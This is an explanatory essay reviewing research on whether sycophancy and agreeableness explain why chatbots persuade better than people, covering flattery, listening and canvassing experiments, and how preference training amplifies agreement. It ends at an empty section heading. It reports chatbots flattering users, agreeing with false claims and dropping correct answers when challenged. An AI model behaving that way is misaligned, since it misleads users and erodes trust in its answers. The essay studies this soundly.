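# Sycophancy and agreeableness as causes of AI persuasion

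## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then train these models to give answers that human raters prefer, and the resulting assistants tend to agree with, praise and reassure their users. In text conversations, they now change people's minds more effectively than human persuaders do, including experts. The agreeableness claim is that chatbots' agreeable behaviour helps explain why they are more persuasive than people.

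Suppose a user tells a chatbot that driverless cars do not belong on public roads because software fails in ways nobody can foresee. The chatbot calls this a thoughtful worry and says that few people reason about the subject so carefully. It then argues that human drivers crash more often than the software does, and that a ban would lead to more deaths. If the user comes away less sure about the ban, the compliment may have contributed, or the rebuttal might have worked just as well without it.

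Persuasion is a change in someone's belief, attitude or decision caused by communication. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or affirming a user more than the facts or the merits warrant. It is the excessive form of agreeableness, a milder and more general disposition to be pleasant, cooperative and slow to confront. Sycophancy is easy to spot in some real conversations. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, includes transcripts in which the chatbot opens with "You've hit the nail on the head" or "YES. YES. A THOUSAND TIMES YES." The compliment about driverless cars is harder to classify, because it is sycophantic only if the user's reasoning was worse than the compliment implied.

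### Substance and manner

Agreement in substance means taking the user's side on the question itself. An accommodating manner means praise, validation, warmth and softened disagreement, whichever side the speaker argues for. The driverless-car chatbot has an accommodating manner but disagrees with the user in substance.

Researchers have often treated sycophancy and agreeableness as the same thing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists what earlier studies counted as sycophancy: agreeing with false statements, endorsing what users did in personal quarrels, supporting their politics, and failing to question how they framed a request for advice. These are all more or less faults in what a chatbot says, and it could commit any of them in a flat tone.

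Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated substance from manner in an experiment. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. Two versions took the user's side as soon as the user stated a view, and two kept presenting pros and cons. Within each pair, one version had instructions to be warm and complimentary and the other to stay neutral and professional. A woman who used the complimentary but balanced version liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

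Chatbots produce this mixture without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 452 people in Britain talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes. The chatbot had instructions to argue to some participants that feminism had gone too far and to others that it had not gone far enough. With the rest, it had no position to defend. It enthusiastically praised the user's insight in 94 to 99 percent of the conversations in each group, so it must often have been praising people it was arguing against.

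*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from inside the models. The researchers used questions with known answers to distinguish three behaviours. Agreement is sycophantic if the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5, even though it answers 6 when the user suggests no answer. Agreement is genuine if the user claims 6 and the model answers 6. Praise, such as "You are brilliant", can come before either answer and is counted separately. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged those numbers over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not, which gave a direction *w*. They then changed the model's internal state *h* to *h* + α*w* as it answered, where α sets the strength of the push. Pushing along the praise direction produced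 more praise and left both kinds of agreement almost unchanged. Pushing along the direction for sycophantic agreement produced more false agreement and hardly any extra praise.

So the two can vary independently, as an experiment on manner requires. But most persuasion concerns topics like feminism, which, unlike arithmetic, have no answer key. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers a way to study sycophancy on such topics. A language model counted the considerations the chatbot raised for and against the user's initial leaning in 10,022 conversations, and separately rated how far the chatbot agreed with the user and how much it flattered them. The chatbot was more likely to raise the same consideration when it favoured the user's initial leaning, so a lopsided count can't be explained by one side having more good arguments alone.

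### Conversion and confirmation

In its simplest form, the claim that agreeableness makes AI persuasive looks self-defeating, because a pure sycophant shifts towards the user's view instead of changing it. For example, a chatbot that drops its case for driverless cars as soon as the user seems displeased has not persuaded the user.

The claim is still tenable if it is about either conversion or confirmation. Conversion is moving someone towards a position they did not hold. Agreeing with the person's existing position cannot help with that, so any help has to come from the AI's manner, perhaps because people who feel respected give an opposing argument a fairer hearing. Confirmation is making someone more certain or more extreme in a position they already hold. Here agreeing with the position may be enough by itself, and praise may add to the effect.

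Evidence that chatbots strengthen people's existing opinions does not show that they can change those opinions. A chatbot that strengthened everyone's existing opinions would be worrying, but this effect would not explain why chatbots are better than people at persuading strangers to give up their opinions.

### Measuring a change of mind

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used what is now the usual procedure in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a text conversation with a human persuader, or a non-political chat with ChatGPT-4o, which served as the control. Afterwards participants rated the stance again. The persuasive effect is the average shift toward the stance among people who talked to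 a persuader, minus the average shift in the control group. If both groups start with the same average rating and the persuaded group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

The control group is needed because people's answers change between two askings even when nobody argues with them. Frantzi and colleagues also had their control group record a short spoken statement of their own views, so that the comparison would remove the effect of merely thinking about the subject.

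This measure is better at detecting conversion than confirmation. If a chatbot agrees with one person who starts at 30 and another who starts at 70, the first might drop to 20 and the second rise to 80. Both views have hardened by ten points, but the average hasn't changed. To detect confirmation, researchers have to group people by their starting positions. Grouping also helps measure conversion, because moving a supporter from 70 to 80 otherwise counts the same as moving an opponent from 30 to 40. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted how many initial opponents became supporters.

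Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes to driverless cars, then sorted people by their starting side. Among users of the neutral-toned chatbots, 72.9 percent held or strengthened their view after talking to the version that took their side, against 57.1 percent after the balanced version. This is thin evidence for the claim, because "held or strengthened" combines people whose views stayed the same with people whose views grew stronger. The average change listed beside these rates was also, if anything, slightly larger for the balanced version.

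### The three links

The agreeableness claim breaks into three parts:

1. Assistants are more accommodating than the people they compete with.
2. Accommodation increases belief change.
3. The extra accommodation accounts for part of the chatbots' lead.

All three have to be true. If flattery doesn't change beliefs, it can't explain persuasion, however much chatbots flatter. If human persuaders flatter just as much, it can't explain chatbots' lead over them. Even if chatbots are more accommodating and accommodation does persuade, it may not be what produces the lead. For example, chatbots might praise people more than humans do, while careful listening is what changes minds. Or praise might harden existing views, while the lead comes from converting opponents.

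Statisticians call this kind of explanation mediation, meaning that a cause produces some of its effect through an intermediate variable. Suppose, as an invented example, that chatbots score 20 points higher than people on a 100-point measure of accommodation, and each point of accommodation adds 0.05 points of persuasion. Accommodation then contributes 20 × 0.05 = 1 point. If the chatbots' total lead in persuasion is 8 points (Hackenburg and colleagues measured 8.2 over ordinary members of the public), accommodation explains an eighth of it, and the other 7 points need another explanation. If each point of accommodation added 0.2 points instead, it would explain half the lead. If accommodation made people harder to persuade, its contribution would be negative, and chatbots would be more persuasive despite it.

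The 0.05 is difficult to estimate from transcripts. Conversations rated as warmer may show bigger shifts even if the warmth didn't cause them, because people may remember a speaker more kindly after being convinced. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional charity canvassers, participants rated the AI higher on all fourteen questions about how it had tried to persuade them. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Open-minded users may also draw more praise from a chatbot and be more willing to change their minds even without it.

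The chatbot's task can also confound the comparison. Frantzi and colleagues classed 98 percent of conversations as sycophantic when the chatbot had no position to defend and about 87 percent when it had one. Having a position also affected which way opinions moved. A simple comparison of sycophantic conversations with the rest would therefore partly compare chatbots without a position to chatbots with one. The researchers adjusted for this but still call their result an association, because they did not assign which conversations would be sycophantic.

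Random assignment deals with these problems. Researchers randomly give half the participants a warm chatbot and the other half a plain one that makes the same arguments. Open-minded people then fall into both groups in roughly equal numbers, and apart from chance, only the difference in manner can explain a difference in attitudes. If the warm instructions raise accommodation by 40 points and persuasion by 2, persuasion rises by 0.05 points for each point of accommodation.

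A test of manner only works if the instructions change manner and nothing else, and change it enough for users to notice. Sun and Wang gave all four of their chatbots the same information about driverless cars, but users rated the complimentary versions only slightly higher for warmth and praise than the neutral ones (4.97 versus 4.81 on a seven-point scale). With a gap that small, finding no effect would be weak evidence against manner as a cause of persuasion. Tests of agreement in substance also depend on the choice of comparison. If an agreeing chatbot and a challenging one produce different results, either the agreement or the challenge could be responsible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* therefore compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one, adds a challenging one in two of its studies, and keeps the instructions on tone the same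 throughout.

That leaves the 20, the gap in accommodation between chatbots and people, which calls for a measure that works on both. The best candidate is the work of Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They wrote 30 statements from dictionary definitions and earlier research, tried them on three samples totalling 877 people, and kept eight. Raters read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and score the chatbot from 1 to 5 on each statement. The statements fall into three groups:

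| Facet | What raters judge |
|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed, or questioned assumptions (the last two count in reverse) |
| Obsequiousness | Whether it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, or tried to get into the user's good graces |
| Excitement | Whether it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage |

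The scale distinguishes chatbots that flatter from those that challenge. In the second sample, chatbots told to flatter and agree averaged 4.09, while those told to challenge averaged 2.70. Raters who found a chatbot sycophantic also tended to find it agreeable, with a correlation of 0.47 in that sample and 0.26 in the next, so the two traits are related but not the same.

The total score is the wrong measure for testing the agreeableness claim. Uncritical Agreement measures substance, and the driverless-car chatbot would score low on it however lavish its compliments. Obsequiousness and Excitement come closer to measuring manner. A bigger obstacle is that Rehani and colleagues tested the scale only on chatbots and doubt that it would work unchanged for human speakers. People may suspect that a flattering colleague wants a promotion but not suspect a chatbot of any ulterior motive.

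### Human and machine flatterers

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, sets out how chatbot sycophancy differs from human sycophancy. The first difference is motive. A human sycophant praises to get something, such as a promotion, a sale or a favour. A chatbot's praise is a by-product of training data and training goals that reward agreement, and the chatbot has no ordinary interests to advance.

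Flattery from a chatbot also differs from human flattery in the power relationship. When employees flatter bosses or advisers flatter politicians, both parties know who ranks higher. A chatbot has no rank, and the user can treat it as an assistant in one message and as an expert or a confidant in the next. The flattery also runs one way, since users gain nothing by flattering a chatbot, and it usually happens in private, with no colleagues present to show disapproval.

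If people discount praise when they see what the flatterer stands to gain, they may not discount a chatbot's praise. That would strengthen the case for conversion, but it would also undermine the calculation above, which assumes that a point of accommodation has the same effect from a chatbot as from a person.

Other differences point the opposite way, because they make chatbots better suited to confirming opinions than to changing them. A skilled human flatterer steers the conversation towards chances to give praise, while a chatbot, as Du and colleagues describe it, mostly waits for the user to state a view and then affirms it. Models that begin with a counterargument also often drop it when the user disagrees.

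People don't always take a chatbot's praise at face value, even when it has no obvious motive to flatter them. Sun and Wang counted 26 participants who voiced suspicion among those whose chatbot both complimented them and took their side. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a human yes-man, whom nobody takes seriously.

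## What research on flattery and listening had found about people and computers

Psychologists studied agreeable persuaders long before chatbots existed, and had several reasons to expect such people to be persuasive. Suppose a woman wants to persuade her neighbour to stop opposing a new bus lane. If she compliments his knowledge of the local roads, he will probably like her more and may give her the benefit of the doubt. If she mentions that she drives to work too, he may assume she cares about his interests. If she listens to him and grants that the lane will slow his commute, he has less need to defend himself. He can also change his mind later without embarrassment, because she never made him look foolish for disagreeing.

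In each of these routes, the woman's manner first changes how her neighbour feels about her or the conversation, and those feelings then change what he believes. Most of the older research measured only the first step.

### What flattery gets the flatterer

*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) defines flattery as praise, accurate or not, that someone uses to make another person like them for personal gain. Psychologists class it as a form of ingratiation, which also includes doing favours and agreeing with the other person's opinions. The term therefore covers both agreeing with what someone says and having an accommodating manner.

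Rogers and colleagues collect several explanations of why flattery works. Praise feels good and raises self-esteem. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and they often feel they owe something in return. Most people also already think fairly well of themselves, so a compliment sounds accurate and they don't look hard at the motive behind it. Flattery may work even when it is obviously insincere. The American Marketing Association describes research from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which people felt better about a shop and its products after compliments they knew to be insincere.

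The standard summary of the older evidence is *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. Both effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker.

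Neither liking nor a better performance review is persuasion in the sense that matters here. A boss who gives a flattering employee a better review has changed her opinion of the employee, but that doesn't tell us whether the employee could talk her out of a view on immigration. Gordon also found a smaller effect on performance reviews than on liking, though the two are closely related, so the effect on less related opinions may be even smaller.

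People who watch flattery react to it differently from the people being flattered. In thirteen studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that people who watched a leader reward a flatterer often concluded that the leader was naive. They explain the difference partly by saying that onlookers get none of the pleasure of the compliment and so pay more attention to the motive. This makes chatbot flattery harder to measure, because the raters who score transcripts for sycophancy are also onlookers and may see grovelling where the user felt appreciated.

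### Disagreeing receptively

A persuader can be accommodating without paying compliments. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied how people use language to show that they are willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They trained an algorithm to recognise the wording that people experience as receptive. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a later study with an updated algorithm, lists the weight given to each kind of wording. Phrases such as "I understand" and "you are right" have by far the largest weights, at about 0.26 each. Softeners such as "maybe" and "I think" have weights below 0.05. Negations such as "would never" have a negative weight, at −0.07. Words that introduce reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", also have a negative weight, but only very slightly.

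A speaker can therefore score well on receptiveness without offering an argument. The benefits that Yeomans and colleagues found were mostly social. Government executives who wrote more receptively in policy discussions struck their partners as better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In the last study, when writers followed a short "recipe" based on the algorithm, readers found them more desirable partners for future work and their messages more persuasive. However, a reader can rate a message as persuasive without changing her opinion.

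Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023), in *Beyond persuasion*, came closer to measuring the second step. They asked supporters of COVID-19 vaccines to write to or talk with people who were hesitant about them. They told some supporters to be as persuasive as possible and trained others in receptiveness. The hesitant participants found the receptive supporters more reasonable and trustworthy, and were more interested in hearing their views on other subjects, but the two groups of supporters were equally persuasive.

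That tie may mean that extra trust doesn't help persuasion, or that it helped enough to make up for some of the receptive writers not trying as hard to persuade. The live conversations in the third experiment are a better comparison because the receptive group received both the training and the instructions to persuade.

A respectful tone seems to make people more willing to consider another view. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* presented 3,231 British and American respondents with counterarguments, written in different ways, on the issue most important to them. Respectful counterarguments left respondents more open to alternative viewpoints, and so did ones that relied on evidence instead of emotion. It made no significant difference whether the argument came from someone in the respondent's own party. However, someone who is open to another view may still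 reject it.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work on receptiveness, compares people with language models directly. The researchers used human and chatbot replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose replies that said yes and had a language model rewrite them to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. Two hundred participants then compared the originals with the rewrites. Rewriting raised the quality rating of human replies by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale but that of chatbot replies by only 0.13, probably in part because the chatbots' originals were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human ones. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Participants also expected the person asking for advice to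 be more likely to listen to the rewrites, but the researchers did not check whether that person would have listened.

The difference between the originals supports the first link in the agreeableness claim, that assistants are more accommodating than the people they compete with, but only weakly. People trying to persuade someone have much more reason to be tactful than strangers passing judgment on Reddit.

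Isley and colleagues also found that manner is hard to change on its own. They tested whether a model became more lenient when it read a quarrel from the user's side instead of in a neutral summary. A score of 0.5 means the user's side made no difference on average, and a higher score means the model deferred to the user. A plain instruction to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models reached a verdict first and then reworded it, the scores stayed at about 0.5. An experimenter who tells a chatbot to be nicer may therefore also make it more deferential, which would spoil a test of manner.

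### Computers that flatter

Researchers studied flattering computers in the laboratory long before language models. In Fogg and Nass (1997), *Silicon sycophants*, 41 participants played a guessing game with a computer. As Miura and Nittono describe the game in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, the participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then guessed. If the guess was wrong, the participant typed in a new question to help the computer guess better next time.

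Fogg and Nass varied the computer's response to that new question. One group got praise and believed that it reflected the quality of their questions. A second group got praise but knew that it had nothing to do with what they had typed. The third group got generic feedback. Compared with the third group, the people who knew the praise was empty were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. They responded similarly to the people who believed the praise.

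This is a striking result for such a simple machine, although each group had only about fourteen people. It also shows that flattery can work without sincerity or a believable motive. But the computer never argued for anything, so participants had no opinion to give up.

A companion experiment, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), measured behaviour. People gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and they worked longer and better for it. So the norm of returning favours applied to machines as well, although people can return a favour without changing their minds.

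In later experiments, the computer could be right or wrong. Lee (2008), in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. The computer gave either only factual feedback or factual feedback with praise for the player's performance. The praise improved impressions of the computer only among women, and only when its text came with a cartoon character. But it also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions.

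Miura and Nittono ran a version of the trivia game with 72 Japanese students and 25 questions. On seven of the questions, the computer told the player that the other answer was probably right and invited them to think again. Students changed their answer 1.2 times on average with a flattering computer, 1.3 times with an insulting one and 2.1 times with one that made no comments. With so few students, those differences could easily be due to chance. Some of the flattered students found the praise hard to believe or irritating, and the researchers suspected these students had taken it as sarcasm.

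Miura and Nittono therefore tried again with the animal game and simpler compliments, such as "That's quite an interesting question. Thank you." Students who received these felt calmer and more relaxed than the others, but they didn't like the computer noticeably more than students who got no comments did, and they were no more willing to do extra work for it afterwards.

Neither experiment found that flattery made people more likely to accept the computer's suggestion on a trivia question, which would be a small but real change of belief. The comparison with modern chatbots is loose, because these computers had only a handful of stock compliments and could not give reasons for their suggestions. Players had little to go on except whether the computer seemed reliable, and praise for wrong answers was a reason to think it wasn't.

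In one experiment from the same tradition, the computer did argue for something. The British Psychological Society describes how 69 students wore a virtual reality helmet and watched a digital head and shoulders talk for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of them, the figure copied their own head movements with a four-second delay. For the rest, it repeated the previous participant's movements. Live Science's *People Respond to Computer's Flattery* reports that the students whose own movements were copied found the figure more persuasive and did not notice the mimicry. The researchers excluded eight students who did notice. This is some evidence that a subtle form of accommodation can help a machine persuade people. As with the messages written to the receptiveness recipe, though, the study measured ratings of persuasiveness, and a high rating is easier to get than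 a changed opinion about campus security.

### Deep canvassing and the role of listening

The best reason to think an accommodating manner could change people's minds came from political campaigning. In deep canvassing, a trained canvasser knocks on a voter's door and talks with them about a group they may be prejudiced against, such as transgender people or immigrants living in the country illegally. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without judging it, and exchanges personal stories instead of delivering a script of arguments. Several randomised trials found that these conversations reduced prejudice and increased support for policies that protect the group.

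Listening seemed a likely cause of persuasion. Everyday experience suggests that people defend their views more when they feel judged, and a canvasser who doesn't judge them gives them nothing to resist. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) list three ways listening might help: by making people less defensive, improving their view of the persuader, or leading them to think harder about what they hear. They also point out that scholars and campaigners widely believed that listening helps persuade people but had rarely tested it.

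The canvassing trials could not show whether listening or storytelling persuaded voters, because the canvassers did both in the same conversation. If the stories alone were responsible, canvassers would have been just as persuasive without listening to the voters' replies. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* raises a related complaint, that nobody knows exactly what the canvassers said or avoided saying.

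Santoro and colleagues tested more or less that. They hired professional canvassers to hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The canvassers posed as ordinary participants. Chance decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. Separately, chance also decided whether the canvasser would practise high-quality, non-judgmental listening. That gave four kinds of conversation:

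| | With high-quality listening | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **With the story** | Both parts of a deep canvass | The story alone |
| **Without the story** | Listening alone | Neither |

The design can detect two benefits of listening. If being heard softens people's views by itself, listening without the story should do better than no listening and no story. If being heard makes people more receptive to a message, the story should have a larger effect with listening than without it. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the conversation and again five weeks later, in case either benefit faded or took time to appear.

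The story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to immigration policy, and the change lasted. As advocates of listening had predicted, participants thought better of canvassers who listened well and thought more about the conversation. But listening did not make the story any more persuasive.

This is stronger evidence than a null result from Sun and Wang's slightly warmer chatbots would be, because participants noticed the listening and it affected their opinion of the canvasser. In terms of the first section's calculation, the canvassers' accommodation increased, but each point of it added almost no persuasion. The story did persuade participants, so the message was not too weak for listening to amplify.

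Porat, one of the researchers, concluded that listening is valuable between people but may change minds less than scholars had thought. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Porat works, suggested that what people say may matter more than how empathetically they say it.

The experiment is a limited guide to the effects of flattery. It covered one topic, immigration, on which many Americans already have firm views. Good listeners also don't necessarily praise anyone, so a canvasser who called every worry about immigration thoughtful might have got a different result. And because participants had already agreed to a conversation and were paid to stay for ten minutes, the experiment couldn't measure whether a pleasant manner keeps people talking. On a doorstep, or in an app that people can close, it might keep them talking long enough to hear the argument. Minson and colleagues found a similar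 effect in their vaccine research, where people were 50 percent more willing to have the conversation if both sides had learned about receptiveness.

### Similar people are not better persuaders

Perceived similarity did not explain persuasion any better. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) combined eight experiments with 6,139 participants. Six of the experiments were canvassing trials on transgender rights, immigration or abortion, and two used video calls between ordinary Democrats and Republicans. People were paired at random or nearly so, which let the researchers compare conversations between people of the same race, gender or age group with conversations between people who differed.

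The researchers also surveyed academics and campaigners, 80 percent of whom expected a canvasser of the voter's own race to be more persuasive. The canvassing conversations moved attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. Sharing a race added 0.007 to that, with a standard error of 0.028, so the true figure plausibly lies between about −0.05 and 0.06. The best estimate is close to zero, but the data don't rule out a modest benefit, because the top of that range is more than half the average effect. Results for gender and age were similar, and the video calls showed no reliable benefit either.

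Broockman and colleagues explain this with dual-process theories of persuasion, which hold that people judge a message by its arguments and evidence when they are thinking hard about it, and otherwise rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems trustworthy or resembles them. People have to reply in a conversation, which keeps them thinking, so the shortcuts should matter less than in an advertisement.

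If that is right, it also applies to flattery. A compliment gives the listener information about the speaker but not about bus lanes, so it should help most when the listener is barely paying attention. The theory fits the listening experiment less well. Listening made participants in that experiment think harder, which should help a good message, but it did not help the story.

Sharing a race or gender is also only one kind of similarity. The eight experiments, all run in the United States, didn't test whether sharing someone's politics helps. A chatbot has no race or age, so it can only seem similar to users by sounding like them or agreeing with them. If it agreed with them on the disputed question, it would no longer be trying to change their minds.

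So even among people, being liked more doesn't always mean changing more minds. Talking to a good listener improved Americans' opinion of the listener but didn't affect their opinion of immigration. When people rate a chatbot as warmer or more understanding than a professional canvasser, those ratings alone don't explain why it changed more minds.

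## How training on human approval made assistants accommodating

Chatbots become accommodating through training. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. People slightly favor answers that agree with the user, and training can make the model favor them strongly.

### From ratings to habits

Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers first train it on examples of good replies, so that it answers questions like an assistant. Preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes next and has three steps.

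First, raters compare answers. Suppose a user writes that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers do. One answer agrees and praises the user's caution, while the other politely says that crash figures show the opposite. A rater picks the answer they think is better, and developers collect many thousands of these choices.

Second, developers fit a reward model, a separate model that gives every answer a score *r*. They choose the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

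P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula predicts that half of raters will choose A if the two scores are equal, 73 percent if A's score is higher by 1, and 88 percent if it is higher by 2.

Third, developers tune the assistant to produce answers with higher scores while staying close to where it started. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the probability after tuning. The tuning aims to maximise

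average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

with both averages taken over the tuned model's answers. The second average, called the KL divergence, is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it drifts away. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, the model would end up giving only its top-scoring answer, even if the reward model had scored it wrongly.

To find the best possible π, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so every answer must have the same marginal value. Differentiating the objective gives that value as r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β. Setting it to the same constant for every answer and solving for π(y) gives

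π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer 55 percent of the time. The reward gap that predicts this is log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. A model that began by giving agreeable answers half the time ends up giving them about 88 percent of the time. With β at 1, the same model would have ended at 55 percent, matching the raters' preference. The smaller β is, the more training exaggerates that preference.

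Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. The share of agreeing answers rises exactly when those answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than the correcting ones. (In the paper, β is the inverse of the β used here, so a larger value means stronger training.) The result also depends on the starting share, so training produces less sycophancy in a model that already gives the correct answer almost every time. If the model in the example had begun with agreeable answers only 1 percent of the time, it would have ended at about 7 percent.

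Real training only approximates the formula, because reward models learn from limited data and tuning is imperfect. The 88 percent figure is an example of how a small preference can grow, not a forecast for any real assistant.

### How much raters favour agreement

The 55 percent in the example is invented but close to what researchers have found. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains choices by paid crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on an open website; and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. A language model scored how far each answer validated the user, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

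| | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

With β still at 0.1, a model that starts out giving agreeable answers 50 percent of the time would give them about 97 percent of the time after training on the preferences in the first two collections. Training on the much weaker preference in Community Alignment would raise the rate to about 73 percent.

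But some of this preference for agreement is justified, because users are often right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user was wrong, results varied by dataset. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader classed as invalid, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally prefer agreement. They add that rewarding agreement, even when it is justified, could teach a model to agree with users more generally.

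Shapira and colleagues studied the next step, the reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and fell on the rest.

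This result is mixed partly because the strength of each preference matters as well as its direction. Suppose an agreeable answer beats nine out of ten possible corrections 60 percent of the time, but loses to the tenth, an unusually clear one, 99 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54 percent of the time, but its average reward advantage is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so training would favour correction. Raters who usually prefer agreement can still produce an honest model if they strongly prefer a very good correction.

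Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. The researchers conjectured this but did not test it.

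The bias can appear without human raters. Language models can do the rating instead, following written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when those criteria emphasise values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using criteria that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by a modest 2.95 percentage points, and the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

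### What the base model already did

Preference training didn't create all of this behaviour. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A year later Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested and attributed more of it to human ratings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises their analysis of Anthropic's data, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training with a model of those ratings sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

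Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. Earlier studies had mostly counted how often a model changed its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this count doesn't separate the strength of a suggestion's effect from the model's initial confidence in its answer.

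They therefore measured both the model's firmness and the push from the user's suggestion. Firmness is how much higher the log-probability of the model's own answer is than that of the suggested one. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Suppose a model's correct answer leads by 3, and the user's "I think the answer is B" cuts the lead to 1. The push is 2, and the model's answer stays the same. If the lead had been 1.5, the same push would have changed the answer.

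Measured this way, sycophancy was two behaviours with different origins. Every base model shifted towards a claim included with the question, and shifted further if the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. That makes sense for a program trained on human writing, in which professors are right more often. Preference training can't be the cause, because base models haven't had any.

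The second behaviour was giving way when challenged. After a model answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers. Every trained assistant dropped correct answers more often than its base model, however confident it had been. When the objection named another answer, most of the assistants gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. A model that was weighing evidence would give up low-confidence answers more often, so this looks more like compliance.

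These models were fairly small, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Still, the second behaviour matters more for persuasion, and it makes a model less persuasive.

### The GPT-4o update and warmer models

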